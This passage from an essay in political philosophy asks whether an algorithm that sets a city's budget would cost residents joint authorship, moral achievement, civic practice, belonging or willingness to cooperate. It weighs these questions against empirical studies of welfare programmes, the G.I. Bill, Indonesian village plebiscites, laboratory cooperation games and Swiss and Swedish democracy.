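Lovett argues that if citizens already have little democratic autonomy, the wish to protect it gives them less reason to keep power from experts. The same reasoning applies to algorithms. But a city can reduce its citizens' ignorance, as the deliberative polls did over a weekend. Lovett and Zuehl add that we may owe people the chance to govern themselves even if they won't get its full value, much as parents may owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions.

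### Can citizens be the authors of an algorithm?

Suppose the residents adopt the system in a referendum and keep the right to revoke it. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a similar case, a small society whose elders make the important decisions but hold power only as long as the community accepts them. The people author the elders' rule, but not what the elders decide. In the same way, the residents would jointly author the arrangement under which the system sets the budget, but not the $6 million allocation for the clinic. Lovett and Zuehl say that authoring only the procedure "falls far short" of fully authoring one's political affairs.

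Residents could come closer to being the authors of the budget by voting on the system's goals. If they decide each year that, for example, shorter waits should count twice as much as green space, they set the budget's overall priorities and leave the details to a calculation. Most voters already leave the details to officials. Residents might even have more authorship than they did when the council set the budget, because they would be voting specifically on the budget, whereas a council election covers many issues at once.

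Citizens could still gradually lose their authorship of political decisions. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru, whose policies are so good that politicians follow them. When one politician departs from its advice, with bad results, the citizens are outraged and vote to let Landru decide everything. Slater asks whether a vote every fifty years on keeping Landru would be enough. He doesn't say exactly how often citizens should vote, but argues that they must authorise policies regularly, because autonomy depends on how a person or a society lives over a long period. They also need some understanding of the policies and the reasons for them, or they can't be responsible for the results. Slater therefore thinks the AI must be explainable, at least to some people who can explain it to the rest.

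After fifty years, most of the people who voted for the system would have died or moved away, but the city could still be its author. Chapman, in *Shared Agency and the Ethics of Democracy*, treats existing institutions as part of a shared plan for governing, which later citizens can revise. Newcomers who understand the system and intend to keep governing through it could therefore share in the plan. But Chapman also expects constitutions to disempower citizens more as they age, as citizens come to find them alienating and powerful interests capture institutions. Lovett imagines a brilliant founder who writes a constitution so detailed and permanent that later generations have almost nothing left to decide. They do better by following it than they would deciding for themselves, but they have no influence over how they are governed. An algorithm that nobody revisits would leave residents in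 much the same position.

Lovett and Zuehl hold that people's authorship depends on having other options that they regard as decent and can coordinate on. By that standard, a legal right to revoke the system is not enough. If the city no longer employs anyone who can write a budget, revoking the system could mean a year without one, and few residents would consider that a decent option. A better test of authorship is whether residents have recently had a real chance to change the system's goals, knew what the current goals had led to, and could have managed without the system. A city that passes this test when it adopts the system could fail it ten years later, even if nobody has changed the code.

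### A people's moral record

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to rule by whoever decides best don't apply if the ruler is an AI. Donahue sees a deeper problem in that such rule gives a people too little opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. This objection is specifically about moral achievement, whereas joint authorship can be about anything, including a golf course.

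Citizens lose the chance to achieve things as a people, though individuals could still be brave or generous under an AI. Suppose one country abolishes slavery after fifty years of petitions, boycotts and votes, while in another an AI abolishes it on its first day in power. Only citizens of the first country can say that their people ended slavery.

In Kapelner's related view, democracy is valuable because it lets citizens use their agency for one another's good by ruling justly together. When the parents gave up the big park, they did something for the patients. The system would have given the patients the same clinic, but no one would have done it for their sake.

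The slavery example also shows the main difficulty with Donahue's argument. The people enslaved for those fifty years would have been better off with the machine, and they suffered for their fellow citizens' moral achievement. The opportunity to do right also let citizens do wrong, and the first country's record includes having had slaves. Lovett and Zuehl are open to the idea that self-government can be regrettable when people use it badly. Donahue's argument is more persuasive when the likely mistakes are ones a decent society could live with, such as building the wrong park.

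Citizens might also achieve something significant together by creating a just AI ruler, but their grandchildren would inherit the results without having had a comparable opportunity.

### Practice in judgement

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that taking part in public affairs improves people. A citizen with power has "to weigh interests not his own", as Slater quotes Mill, and to settle conflicting claims by some rule other than private preference. The parents had to do this at the hearing when the nurse told them about the patients. If the system had decided, they would have had no reason to think about the patients.

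Slater adds that people with no direct role in decisions may stop keeping up with politics. This would also weaken the right to revoke an algorithm, because residents who had not followed the budget for years would be poor judges of whether to keep the algorithm.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compares letting digital twins deliberate for us to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The robots may lift a great deal, but we don't get any stronger. Tang accepts that the twins' policies can be extremely good, so the objection is only about the effect on the people they replace. The comparison works less well for the patients, who want a clinic more than they want their neighbours to practise deliberating.

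Jason Brennan, who argues for rule by the knowledgeable, thinks Mill was wrong about the effects of politics. He argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that political participation tends to make people worse, by turning those who care little about politics into "hooligans", who follow it the way sports fans follow a team. Some of the research Lovett describes supports this. In one experiment, people could choose which arguments about gun control to read. They mostly chose arguments for their own side, rated those arguments as stronger than other people did, and ended up with more extreme views. The people most inclined to reason this way also tend to be the most knowledgeable, so education alone may not prevent it.

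But those participants sat alone at a computer and chose what to read. The parents at the hearing had to listen to a nurse they had not chosen, and people in deliberative polls hear from experts and from strangers who disagree with them. Mill's examples included juries and parish offices, where people have to deal with a particular case and with one another. Mill and Brennan could each be right about a different kind of participation. If so, replacing a bitter referendum campaign with an algorithm might do citizens some good, while replacing the hearing would deprive them of useful practice.

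### What is it worth?

Participation takes time, and many people would rather spend it on something else. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, whom Lovett quotes, wrote that the "last thing people want" is to be more involved in political decisions. If 300 residents spend two hours at each of the two hearings, the hearings take up 1,200 hours that residents could have spent with their children or sleeping.

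On Lovett's account, a choice made in ignorance is less autonomous, but it does less damage to the autonomy of a person's whole life if they freely chose the ignorance. This suggests that a resident who knowingly gives up politics for an allotment loses less than one whom the city shuts out. Residents can't make this choice separately, however. When the council decides, anyone bored by budgets can stay at home, but if the majority hands the budget to an algorithm, the people who enjoyed arguing about it lose their chance too.

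Injustice is a more serious drawback of self-government than lost evenings. Lovett and Zuehl imagine an algorithm, created by a reliable deity, that turns information about a society into perfectly just laws. They think citizens would lose something important by replacing their legislature with it, but concede that there are "weighty reasons" to do so in a society as unjust as ours. They don't say how much injustice citizens should put up with to remain joint authors.

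What citizens lose depends partly on who bears the injustice. People benefit from authorship of the laws mostly when they take part and sometimes win, but unjust laws often do the most harm to people who rarely win. Someone who has spent years on a waiting list because nobody on the council cared has little authorship to lose and much to gain from a fairer algorithm. For such residents, agency is a weak reason to keep the council, unless they expect to need a vote when the algorithm goes wrong.

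In the city, the council and the system produced identical budgets, so the council's was no less just. Even if joint authorship had only modest value, it could then justify two evenings in a school hall. Joint authorship would be much harder to justify if the council's budget had left the patients waiting six weeks and the system's had not.

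## Does sharing out public goods make people members of a community?

According to the belonging objection, the hearing may have made the patients members of the city, as well as giving them a clinic, because people from the other side of the city listened to their case. Delivering services efficiently could not have made them members in this way.

The objection combines three claims. Deciding together turns a set of residents into a people. The way a government gives people things shows them what standing they have. And some goods exist only when people share them, so adding up individual valuations leaves those goods out.

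### Becoming a people

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people must already be a people before it can give itself to a king. He thought it becomes one through an agreement in which everyone accepts the direction of a common will and in return counts as an inseparable part of the whole. Hannah Arendt's account in *The Human Condition* (1958) requires less unity. She compared the public world to a table, which connects the people sitting around it and also keeps them apart. They needn't think alike, but they need something between them to discuss and act on. Benjamin Barber, who defended participatory politics in *Strong Democracy* (1984), held that democracy relies on habits of cooperation and mutual responsibility. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) summarises the argument as being that people acquire these habits in actual institutions,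 not from abstract ideals.

The claim has a gap, because somebody has to decide who may take part in the first decision, and the group can't vote on that before it exists. Rousseau saw a related problem: people would need public spirit before they had the good laws that create it. He proposed a lawgiver of extraordinary intelligence who drafts the laws but has no right to enact them. The city's system could likewise draft a budget each year and leave the residents to adopt, amend or reject it, and nothing in Rousseau's argument would count against that.

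If the system also enacted the budget and the city published the figures, residents would still have a common subject to argue about. But their arguments wouldn't decide anything, so they would be less likely to form the habits that Barber thought democracy relies on.

People can form lasting ties without deciding anything together. *Military Service, Combat Experience, and Civic Participation* (Wilson and Ruger, 2020) describes research on Union Army veterans who moved to new places after the American Civil War. Decades later, they were much more likely to live near men from their own wartime company than near other veterans or even relatives. Soldiers don't vote on their orders, so shared effort and danger must have been enough to form these ties. Choirs and football clubs also create ties through shared effort, but their members mostly choose one another, whereas a city budget connects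 parents with patients they would probably never have met. The claim that people become a community by making political decisions together is plausible for those who share little besides a government, but it is too strong if it means that only politics can create a community.

### Standing in the eyes of others

G. W. F. Hegel argued that people can't establish their freedom and worth alone, because they need recognition from others whose views count. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), a master forces a slave to defer to him but gains little by it, since he doesn't consider the slave's respect worth having. The contemporary philosopher Axel Honneth distinguishes three kinds of recognition: love from the people close to us, respect as a person with the same rights as others, and esteem for what we contribute.

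*Alienation and Political Belonging in Rousseau, Hegel, Du Bois, and King* (Buck, 2022) describes how people become alienated when recognition fails and they can't reconcile who they take themselves to be with how others regard them. Buck quotes Alicia Garza, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter, who said the movement was also about being able to walk down the street "with your head held high".

Expressive theories apply this idea to public action. In a 2000 article, Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes argued that a state can wrong people through the attitude its policies express, and that a policy's public meaning matters more to this than what officials privately intended. If a state sent Black and white children to separate schools with identical budgets and equally good teachers, it would still be treating the Black children as inferior, though a record of who got what would not show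 this wrong.

A rule applied by computer can express respect for people's rights. If every household below a certain income gets the same heating benefit, nobody has to please an official or tell a sad enough story to get it. Esteem is harder to automate, because a warm letter written by software about a nurse's thirty years of service means little unless some person endorses it. That person needn't handle the individual case. Pensioners don't feel slighted when a computer prints their payment notice, presumably because they see the pension as coming from their fellow citizens.

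### What people learn at the welfare office

The way public goods are given out may affect people's sense of their standing. Most of the evidence on this comes from American social programmes, whose benefits are public goods only in the everyday sense. Mettler and Soss argue in *The Consequences of Public Policy for Democratic Citizenship* that government policies help to make citizens, partly by shaping how people see themselves and one another.

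Soss (1999), in *Lessons of Welfare*, examined what clients learn about government from the programmes they depend on. Clients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare programme for poor families, depended on caseworkers whose control over benefits could seem arbitrary. Social Security Disability Insurance is complicated, but its clients felt that rules governed it, that they had a voice, and that it would eventually settle their problems fairly. According to Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, clients of both programmes drew conclusions about government in general. The disability clients thought it open and responsive, while the welfare clients thought it arbitrary and felt they had little say. Soss argues that this happens because most people deal with government through its offices and never deal with a legislature.

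The study interviewed a small sample, and the two groups differed in more than their programmes. Disability insurance goes to people with a work record, whereas families on welfare remained below the poverty line even with their payments. Poverty itself might explain part of the contrast. *The Political Implications of Economic Lives* (2024), also based on in-depth interviews, found that people in extreme economic insecurity talked about politics as a world removed from their own.

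Soss later joined a larger test. Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009), in *From Policy to Polity*, used a survey of 7,529 parents of young children in large American cities. They compared three programmes for people on low incomes:

| Programme | How it treats recipients | Odds of voting | Odds of joining in a civic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the successor to the welfare programme Soss had studied | Caseworkers direct, supervise and penalise them | 13% lower | 16% lower |
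| Public housing | Officials apply regulations and have little contact with them | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Head Start, a preschool programme | Parents sit on local councils that help run it | No clear difference | 23% higher |

The 13% is a reduction in the odds of voting, not the probability, compared with similar parents who were not in the programme. If 50 out of 100 parents outside the programme would vote, 46 or 47 out of 100 similar parents in it would.

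People who go on welfare might have been less likely to vote anyway, so Bruch and colleagues controlled for things that political surveys seldom record, such as drug use, criminal convictions and having had the electricity cut off. They also compared states. In the 16 states with the strictest combinations of work requirements, time limits and penalties, TANF recipients had 22% lower odds of voting and 31% lower odds of joining a civic group. In eight more lenient states, there was no clear difference. This difference between states is harder to attribute to the kind of person who goes on welfare, though strict states may also discourage poor people from taking part in other ways.

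The timing is a further weakness. The voting question was about November 2000, but parents counted as recipients if they reported receiving TANF when their child was about one or three years old. All the age-three interviews took place after the election, so some parents may have voted, or stayed at home, before they ever received a payment. The survey also had no questions about how officials treated parents. Bruch and colleagues infer that parents learned from their dealings with authority, but Head Start parents also met other parents, who may have recruited them into other groups.

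The public housing result is the most useful one for the dispute about algorithms. Allocation by impersonal rules seems to have done little harm and no visible good. But research from outside the United States that Campbell reviews found that clients of programmes run by consistent rules felt officials treated them with "respect and dignity". A city that replaced a capricious caseworker with a clear formula might therefore improve its residents' sense of belonging, but it wouldn't give them what parents apparently got from helping to run Head Start.

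The formula would still have to be decent. The comparison between states measured how harsh the rules were, not whether a human applied them. Software could enforce all those time limits and penalties, perhaps with fewer exceptions.

### A benefit that made people join things

The G.I. Bill of 1944 is the best-known case of a benefit that seems to have strengthened citizenship. It paid for Second World War veterans to study or train, and 51% of them used it. About 2.2 million went to college or graduate school and 5.6 million trained for trades such as car repair and construction. Mettler (2002), in *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement*, surveyed veterans by post in 1998 and also interviewed some. Those who had used the education benefits reported being involved in 50% more civic associations than those who had not, and had been significantly more active in politics.

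Mettler's two explanations are that education gave the veterans skills and connections, and that many of them felt they owed something in return. Mettler's *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy* describes Luke LaPorta, who would never have gone to college without what he called "a hell of a gift", and who went on to set up Little League baseball teams all over central New York.

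Nearly two-thirds of the veterans had died by 1998, and the survivors were recalling events from decades earlier. Men who signed up for a course may also have already been more inclined to join things. Wilson and Ruger add that Mettler's data included only veterans, so they can't show what military service contributed. In their own analysis of a national survey, veterans took part in more groups than other men, combat veterans most of all, and education explained little of the difference. Mettler's comparison still holds, because both groups had served, but the survey suggests that the G.I. Bill was only one reason why veterans were active citizens.

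Eligibility for the G.I. Bill depended on a service record, which a computer could have checked. The benefits probably felt like a gift because other Americans had decided to give them. A veterans' association proposed the law, its local branches lobbied for it, and Congress passed it. A computer could have run the programme without changing that feeling, but the same cheque might have meant less if a computer had also decided that veterans should get it.

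The money people receive from a programme may matter more than any message it sends. In *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy*, Ternullo studied Old-Age Assistance, an American programme of the 1930s that paid poor elderly people after caseworkers had inspected their private lives. States differed in how much they raised payments and how many people they covered. Ternullo compared changes in turnout between 1932 and 1940 in counties with many and few elderly residents. An average increase in payments raised turnout by 0.93 percentage points in counties with many elderly residents, while covering more people had no effect. If the stigma of the inspections had driven people away from politics, wider coverage should have lowered turnout. The data are for counties, though, so they don't show whether the additional voters were recipients.

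In a study of food stamps, which help poor Americans buy groceries, Plutzer (2010) found signs that inclusion matters. Young adults who had grown up poor voted more in states where the programme reached more of the people it was meant for. According to Campbell, the gap in participation between poor and other young adults was half as large in the tenth-best state as in the tenth-worst. But Plutzer didn't know which families had received food stamps, and states where the programme reached more people may differ in many other ways.

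The evidence is weaker still on whether allocation changes how other citizens see the recipients, which is half of what recognition means. In 1996, Congress added to welfare the work requirements and time limits that most Americans said they wanted. Campbell reports that the public's opinion of recipients did not improve afterwards.

### Goods that exist only when people share them

The claim about shared goods is a problem for any method that adds up individual valuations. Suppose the three households in the street-lamp example are considering a $60 street party. Each would pay nothing to hold it alone, $10 if one other household came, and $30 if both others did. The party is worth $90 if all three come, so they should hold it. But a household asked in a survey what a party is worth can only sensibly answer that it depends on who else is coming.

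A well-designed system could handle this by asking about different guest lists. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a deeper difficulty about communal goods, such as the conviviality of a party. Each guest enjoys the fact that everyone is enjoying it together, so nobody can describe one guest's benefit without mentioning the others. The $30 records how much a household would pay for this, but it makes the evening look like three separate private benefits in the same street.

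Charles Taylor made a related argument about culture and language in the essay *Irreducibly Social Goods*. A dam is a public good in the economist's sense, but we can list its benefits house by house. We can't divide a language this way, because it belongs to nobody in particular and makes possible many of the thoughts and wants that people value. Asking speakers what their language is worth to them assumes that they could judge its value from outside it.

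If a city's library offers books and classes in a minority language, a system that follows usage will cut their funding as the number of readers falls, and the cuts will reduce the number further. Each year's budget could match residents' preferences exactly while the language disappeared. The city could prevent this by reserving money for the language before the system adds up valuations. But somebody has to decide that the language deserves the money, and the speakers' individual valuations can't settle that. Councils neglect minority languages too, so the argument supports public discussion of such goods more than any particular institution.

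The hearing was partly a good of this kind, since nobody can have a public discussion alone. The system could fund hearings after detecting that residents valued them, but if those hearings decided nothing, residents would be paying for an imitation of the ones they had lost.

### The people whom politics leaves out

Politics also divides people. After a five-to-four vote, some residents will mainly remember that the other side took their park. A council may also be elected by only some of the people it governs. Children can't vote, and in most places neither can many foreign residents, even if they pay local taxes and wait six weeks for the same doctor. The city's system, by contrast, counts everyone who answers the survey or uses a service.

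That is an advantage for a foreign resident whose needs the council ignored, but it doesn't make them a full member. The system puts foreigners and citizens on the same level by taking the decision away from citizens, when the city could instead have given foreigners a vote.

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to the ideal of community itself. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that people who long for community tend to want everyone to understand and identify with one another, which encourages them to shut out anyone who seems different. She preferred an ideal of city life in which strangers share streets and institutions without becoming alike. Buck, who is much more sympathetic to belonging, also warns that theories of it risk endorsing a forced and even violent sameness. These warnings weaken any version of the objection that requires residents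 to feel like one family. They don't support the system, because Young also complained that theories of justice concentrate on who gets what and neglect who has the power to decide.

Officials can also humiliate people. A caseworker can ask a mother about her love life in front of a full waiting room, or treat her as a liar until she proves otherwise. A formula that needs only her income would spare her this, which may be why some people who expect prejudice from officials would rather deal with a computer. For someone like her, the personal encounter that critics want to protect has been mostly a source of shame. The Institute for Responsive Government's *Democracy that Delivers*, based on interviews with 260 people enrolled in American health and food programmes, recommends that agencies consult the people they serve more often and more thoughtfully. Such consultation could let the mother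 help write the rule without having to see a caseworker.

### Does belonging add anything to equality and agency?

Much of what the critics say about belonging is about people's equal standing or their part in making decisions. Segregated schools and welfare offices that treat clients with contempt are wrong because they deny people equal standing. The idea that people become a people by deciding together depends largely on their joint authorship of the decision. On Buck's account, too, nobody can fully belong to a political community unless it protects their equal standing and their capacity for self-determination.

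To test whether belonging adds anything to equality and agency, imagine residents who vote on every line of the budget by phone. Their votes count equally, and they campaign together enough to be joint authors of the result, but they know nothing about life in other districts and don't care. They lack the concern for one another that the parents showed when they gave up the big park. That concern is valuable in its own right, so belonging is distinct from equality and agency. But neighbours can still look after one another when the budget is automated, and keeping the council doesn't guarantee that they will. Belonging is therefore weak as a separate objection to the system, except where the budget covers something like the minority language, whose value the system can't determine by surveying residents one at a time.

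## Does having a say change what people contribute and accept?

The residents in the story of the two budgets had nothing to do after the money was allocated, but residents of a real city would have to pay the taxes, perhaps help look after the park, and accept the budget even if they wanted a different one. Defenders of the council often predict that people do all this more willingly if they have had a say. The earlier instrumental argument about residents who would look after a park only if they had voted for it depends on this prediction.

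It is easy to find evidence for the prediction, but hard to tell whether having a say is the cause. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites research in which farmers broke irrigation rules less often if they had written the rules themselves, and in which tax evasion was lower in Swiss cantons where citizens took more part in politics. But farmers who can agree on rules may be unusually cooperative to begin with, and they may write better rules than an official would. To isolate the effect of having a say, researchers have to compare similar people who get the same result in different ways, as in the example of the city with two identical budgets.

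### A ballot in 49 villages

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, came close to making this comparison with real public goods. In 2005, Indonesian villages were choosing projects such as roads, irrigation and clean water to propose to a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. Each village could propose one general project and one chosen by its women, and a forum of several villages then decided which proposals to fund. Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose their proposals by direct vote, with all adults eligible to vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. Another 32 villages chose theirs through the programme's usual meetings.

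Anyone could attend the meetings, but on average only about 48 people did, in villages averaging 2,200 people. Most of them were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. In the plebiscites, people voted near their homes, using ballots with a picture of each project. An average of 807 people voted, or 79% of those eligible. Both kinds of village listed their options in the same way, with each hamlet nominating one general project and one women's project.

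Voting made almost no difference to the type of general project that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 61% of the choices at meetings and 59% in plebiscites, though the plebiscites moved some projects to smaller and more central hamlets. The women's projects changed more. They moved to poorer hamlets, which suggests that poorer women gained influence, but they also became more like the projects that village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that leaders may have had more control over what the poorer hamlets nominated, so a poor hamlet could win the vote with a project that its leaders had picked.

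People were much happier with plebiscites than with meetings. The share who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in the plebiscite villages, and the share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher. When Olken asked whether they would contribute labour if the project went ahead, 70% said yes in the meeting villages and 84% in the plebiscite villages. Slightly fewer people offered money in the plebiscite villages, but that difference could be due to chance.

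Two findings suggest that most of this came from the procedure. Both men and women had voted on the general project and were more satisfied with it, while only women had voted on the women's project and were more satisfied with that one. When Olken adjusted for the type of project, whether it was in the person's own hamlet, and whether it was the option they liked best, the effect on people's willingness to contribute something fell from 17 points to 10. Better-matched projects may therefore explain part of the effect, but most of it remained.

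Another possibility is that the losers got something in return. In one village, the head persuaded people in a hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. People in plebiscite villages were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had lobbied them. However, Olken found no systematic evidence that such deals explained the results.

The experiment supports the view that participation matters, but it offers less support for hearings. In Olken's villages, the meeting was the procedure most like a hearing, and people preferred the ballot that replaced it. Villagers who voted by ballot didn't discuss village development any more than people elsewhere did, so the gain seems to have come from letting about 20 times as many people take part, for roughly ten minutes each instead of three hours. A system that surveyed all 200,000 residents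 would reach even more people. But the villagers knew that their ballots would choose the proposal, while survey respondents would only supply data for an estimate. The experiment can't show how much that difference matters.

The study also can't show whether the villagers kept their promises, because it ended before construction began. The effects were strongest in poor villages. A plebiscite raised ratings of the project's fairness by about 12 points on a 100-point scale in a village poorer than nine-tenths of the others, but made no difference in a village richer than nine-tenths of them. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the results to a city with $12 million to spend.

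### A fine that people chose

The experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues measured what people did instead of what they said they would do. Students at Brown University played a game in groups of four, with a computer assigning new pairs in each round. If both players in a pair cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 60. Players therefore earned more by not cooperating, whatever their partner did, and by the tenth round only 7% were cooperating.

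The students then voted on whether to introduce a fine that would cut the reward for cheating a cooperative partner from 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating becomes the best reply to a partner who cooperates. But a player who cooperates alone gets only 10 points, so cooperating makes sense only for someone who is at least 94% sure that their partner will cooperate too.

Groups that vote for a fine probably contain more people who want to cooperate, so they would do better under any rule. To get around this, the computer randomly determined whether each group's votes counted. If they didn't, it also randomly determined whether the group would have the fine. The players learned whether there was a fine and whether their votes had decided it. Dal Bó and colleagues could then compare people who had voted the same way and now faced the same rule, but differed in whether the vote or the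 computer had chosen it. The table gives the share who cooperated in the next round.

| How the player had voted | Fine, chosen by the group | Fine, imposed by the computer | No fine, chosen by the group | No fine, imposed by the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |

People who had voted for the fine were much more likely to cooperate when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. People who had voted against it at first cooperated equally in both cases, although some became more cooperative in later rounds as they met cooperative partners. For the mix of voters found in groups that chose the fine, cooperation rose by 36 percentage points when the computer imposed it and by 50 when the group chose it.

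A simpler explanation, that the vote gave people information, accounts for only about a fifth of the effect by one estimate. If your group has chosen the fine, you know that at least two of its four members wanted it, so your partner is more likely to be trustworthy. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with 148 more students, some of whom learned that at least two members had voted for the fine before the computer imposed it. Of those who had voted for it themselves, 62.5% cooperated, compared with 58% without this information and 82% in groups that had chosen the fine.

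This experiment is the clearest evidence that a rule can work better because people chose it. But everyone voted, and people in the comparison group had just seen their votes replaced by a computer's choice. Part of the difference may therefore reflect annoyance that their votes didn't count, even among those who got the fine they wanted. The computer also chose at random, whereas the city's system tries to work out what people prefer.

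The effect doesn't appear everywhere, either. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2024), in *The democracy effect*, developed a new way to estimate it and found it again in the 2010 data, but not in a newer experiment. In that experiment, according to an earlier version of the paper, people worked at a real task and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. Other experiments with real tasks have also found surprisingly weak effects. One possible reason is that choosing a rule together mainly helps people trust one another to follow it. Such trust would matter more for a park that needs twenty volunteers, because few people want to weed it alone, than for a patient deciding whether to turn up for an appointment.

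### When voting changes the rule as well

Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, found a much larger effect on contributions to a public good. In their experiment, 76 online groups of five played for 25 rounds. In each round, everyone received 10 units of money and decided how much to put into a common pool, which the researchers then doubled. In some groups, the pool was always split equally. In the others, members could abstain or vote to share it among everyone, among those who had contributed at least the average, or among those who had contributed no more than the average. Depending on the group, a vote cost nothing, 1 unit or 3 units.

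| Condition | Mean contribution (of 10) | Abstention rate | Mean return from the pool, minus voting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no voting | 3.88 | – | 7.76 |
| Voting is free | 6.99 | 2.4% | 13.98 |
| A vote costs 1 unit | 6.44 | 26.7% | 12.16 |
| A vote costs 3 units | 5.12 | 40.0% | 8.47 |

Contributions fell steadily in the groups without voting, as they usually do in such games. They rose over time where voting was free.

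Voting also let groups change how they shared the money, so not all of this can be credited to having a say. Suppose four members contribute all 10 of their units and the fifth contributes nothing. The pool doubles from 40 to 80. If everyone gets an equal share of 16, the free rider ends with 26 units and the others with 16. If the money goes only to those who contributed at least the average, the four get 20 each and the free rider keeps only the original 10. Most active voters chose to reward contributors, and under that rule a selfish person has good reason to contribute.

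A computer could have applied the same rule without asking anyone. To measure the effect of the vote itself, the experiment would have needed groups that had the rule imposed on them, as Dal Bó's computer imposed the fine on some groups. Salahshour and colleagues accept this, and claim only that a democratically chosen way of sharing the money did better than an equal split, not that voting alone raised contributions.

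The results on the cost of voting bear more directly on the city. When voting was expensive, members who still voted were no more inclined to reward free riders, but fewer members voted. Abstainers could benefit from a rule that others paid to maintain. When voting cost 3 units and a group had both voters and abstainers, abstainers received an average of 1.84 units more from the pool than voters did, after subtracting voting costs. When abstaining was profitable in one round, more people abstained in the next. The city's hearings have a similar problem, because the parents who spend two evenings arguing for a park share it with everyone who stayed at home.

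Participants also misremembered how much they had taken part. When a vote cost 3 units, they reported more votes for rewarding contributors and fewer abstentions than were recorded. If a city asked residents whether they had been involved in the budget, they could therefore overstate their involvement.

Making participation easier might solve part of this problem, and with AI proxies, voting would take almost no effort. But the experiment can't show whether people would contribute as much under a rule chosen by their proxies, because players made their own voting decisions in every round, even when voting was free.

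### Citizens and foreigners in Switzerland

People might value having a say even if it doesn't change what they do. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, use the term "procedural utility" for the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, apart from what it gives them. They looked for it in Switzerland, where cantons differ in how easily citizens can call a referendum.

According to *Outcome, Process & Power in Direct Democracy*, people report much higher well-being where direct democratic rights are stronger. To test whether this comes only from better policies or also from taking part, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with resident foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote on them. They reasoned that foreigners gain only from better policies, while citizens also gain from taking part, so any extra gain for citizens measures the value of taking part.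 They found that stronger rights raised citizens' well-being more than foreigners'.

The comparison works only if good policies benefit citizens and foreigners equally, and citizens may vote for policies that suit themselves. Until the 2000s, some Swiss municipalities let residents vote on their neighbours' applications for citizenship. Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner later found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once elected politicians made these decisions instead. Foreigners in places with a lot of direct democracy may therefore have been less happy because of what the voters decided. Olken makes the more general criticism that stronger direct democracy also changes policy, which makes the Swiss results hard to interpret.

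The link between direct democracy and well-being is also in doubt. David Dorn and co-authors re-examined it in 2008 with newer Swiss data and found no robust relationship with life satisfaction. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker referendum rights, so a cultural difference between regions can easily be mistaken for an effect of democracy. Olken's village experiment is better evidence for procedural utility, because he assigned the procedure at random and the general projects hardly changed.

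### Winners, losers and the procedure

The council's defenders care most about the residents who didn't get what they wanted. Werner notes that losers' consent is a central problem for any democracy, because people who lose are less satisfied with the result and tend to see the decision as less legitimate. If a good procedure could persuade the parents to accept the small park, that would be a strong argument for the procedure.

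A large set of Swedish experiments suggests that having a say would persuade few people to accept a decision. In some, people said whether they wanted to ban religious symbols in local schools, and then read that experts, elected politicians or voters in a referendum had decided for or against a ban. In others, researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The classes decided in different ways, and the pupils then rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the result.

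Across 27 experiments, getting the outcome they preferred affected people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. This held even when the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by politicians or experts, probably the biggest procedural change a government can make. Whether politicians or experts decided rarely made any difference. In a further experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults, on whether their municipality should ban begging, holding a referendum instead of letting the council decide had no clear effect on acceptance.

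In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got the outcome they wanted rated the procedure as fairer than others did. This weakens an older argument for fair procedures, which relied on the finding that people who consider a procedure fair are more willing to accept its results. The finding is correct, but some of those people consider the procedure fair because they like the result.

In the city's dispute, the comparison between outcomes and procedures weakens the council's case less than it seems to. Residents prefer different budgets, so no budget can satisfy them all. Because the council and the system produced the same budget, the same people lost under both, and the only difference left is the effect of the procedure, even if it is small. A bigger problem for the council's case is that people accepted decisions by experts about as readily as decisions by politicians. If residents came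 to see the system as a kind of expert, replacing the council might reduce acceptance only slightly, though only experiments with an algorithm as the decision-maker can test that.

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. They argue that losers can't realistically be expected to be as content as winners, and should instead be compared with losers under ordinary representative government. In all twelve experiments, people considered a participatory procedure fairer than a representative one, even when they disliked the outcome. This is compatible with the Swedish results, because losing a referendum feels worse than winning one but can still feel fairer than having politicians impose the same result. Feeling that a decision was fair is also a weaker reaction than being willing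 to accept it.

Werner and Marien's finding supports participation more than it supports the council, which is a representative body. The hearings might help if residents thought they made a difference. Esaiasson and co-authors used a survey experiment and a real case to study how politicians can get people to accept a decision. Listening to citizens and explaining the decision to them worked better than following majority opinion, but only if citizens believed that the politicians had paid attention. Those who lost found this hard to believe. The parents who held out for the big park may therefore leave the hearing thinking that nobody listened, even if all nine councillors did.

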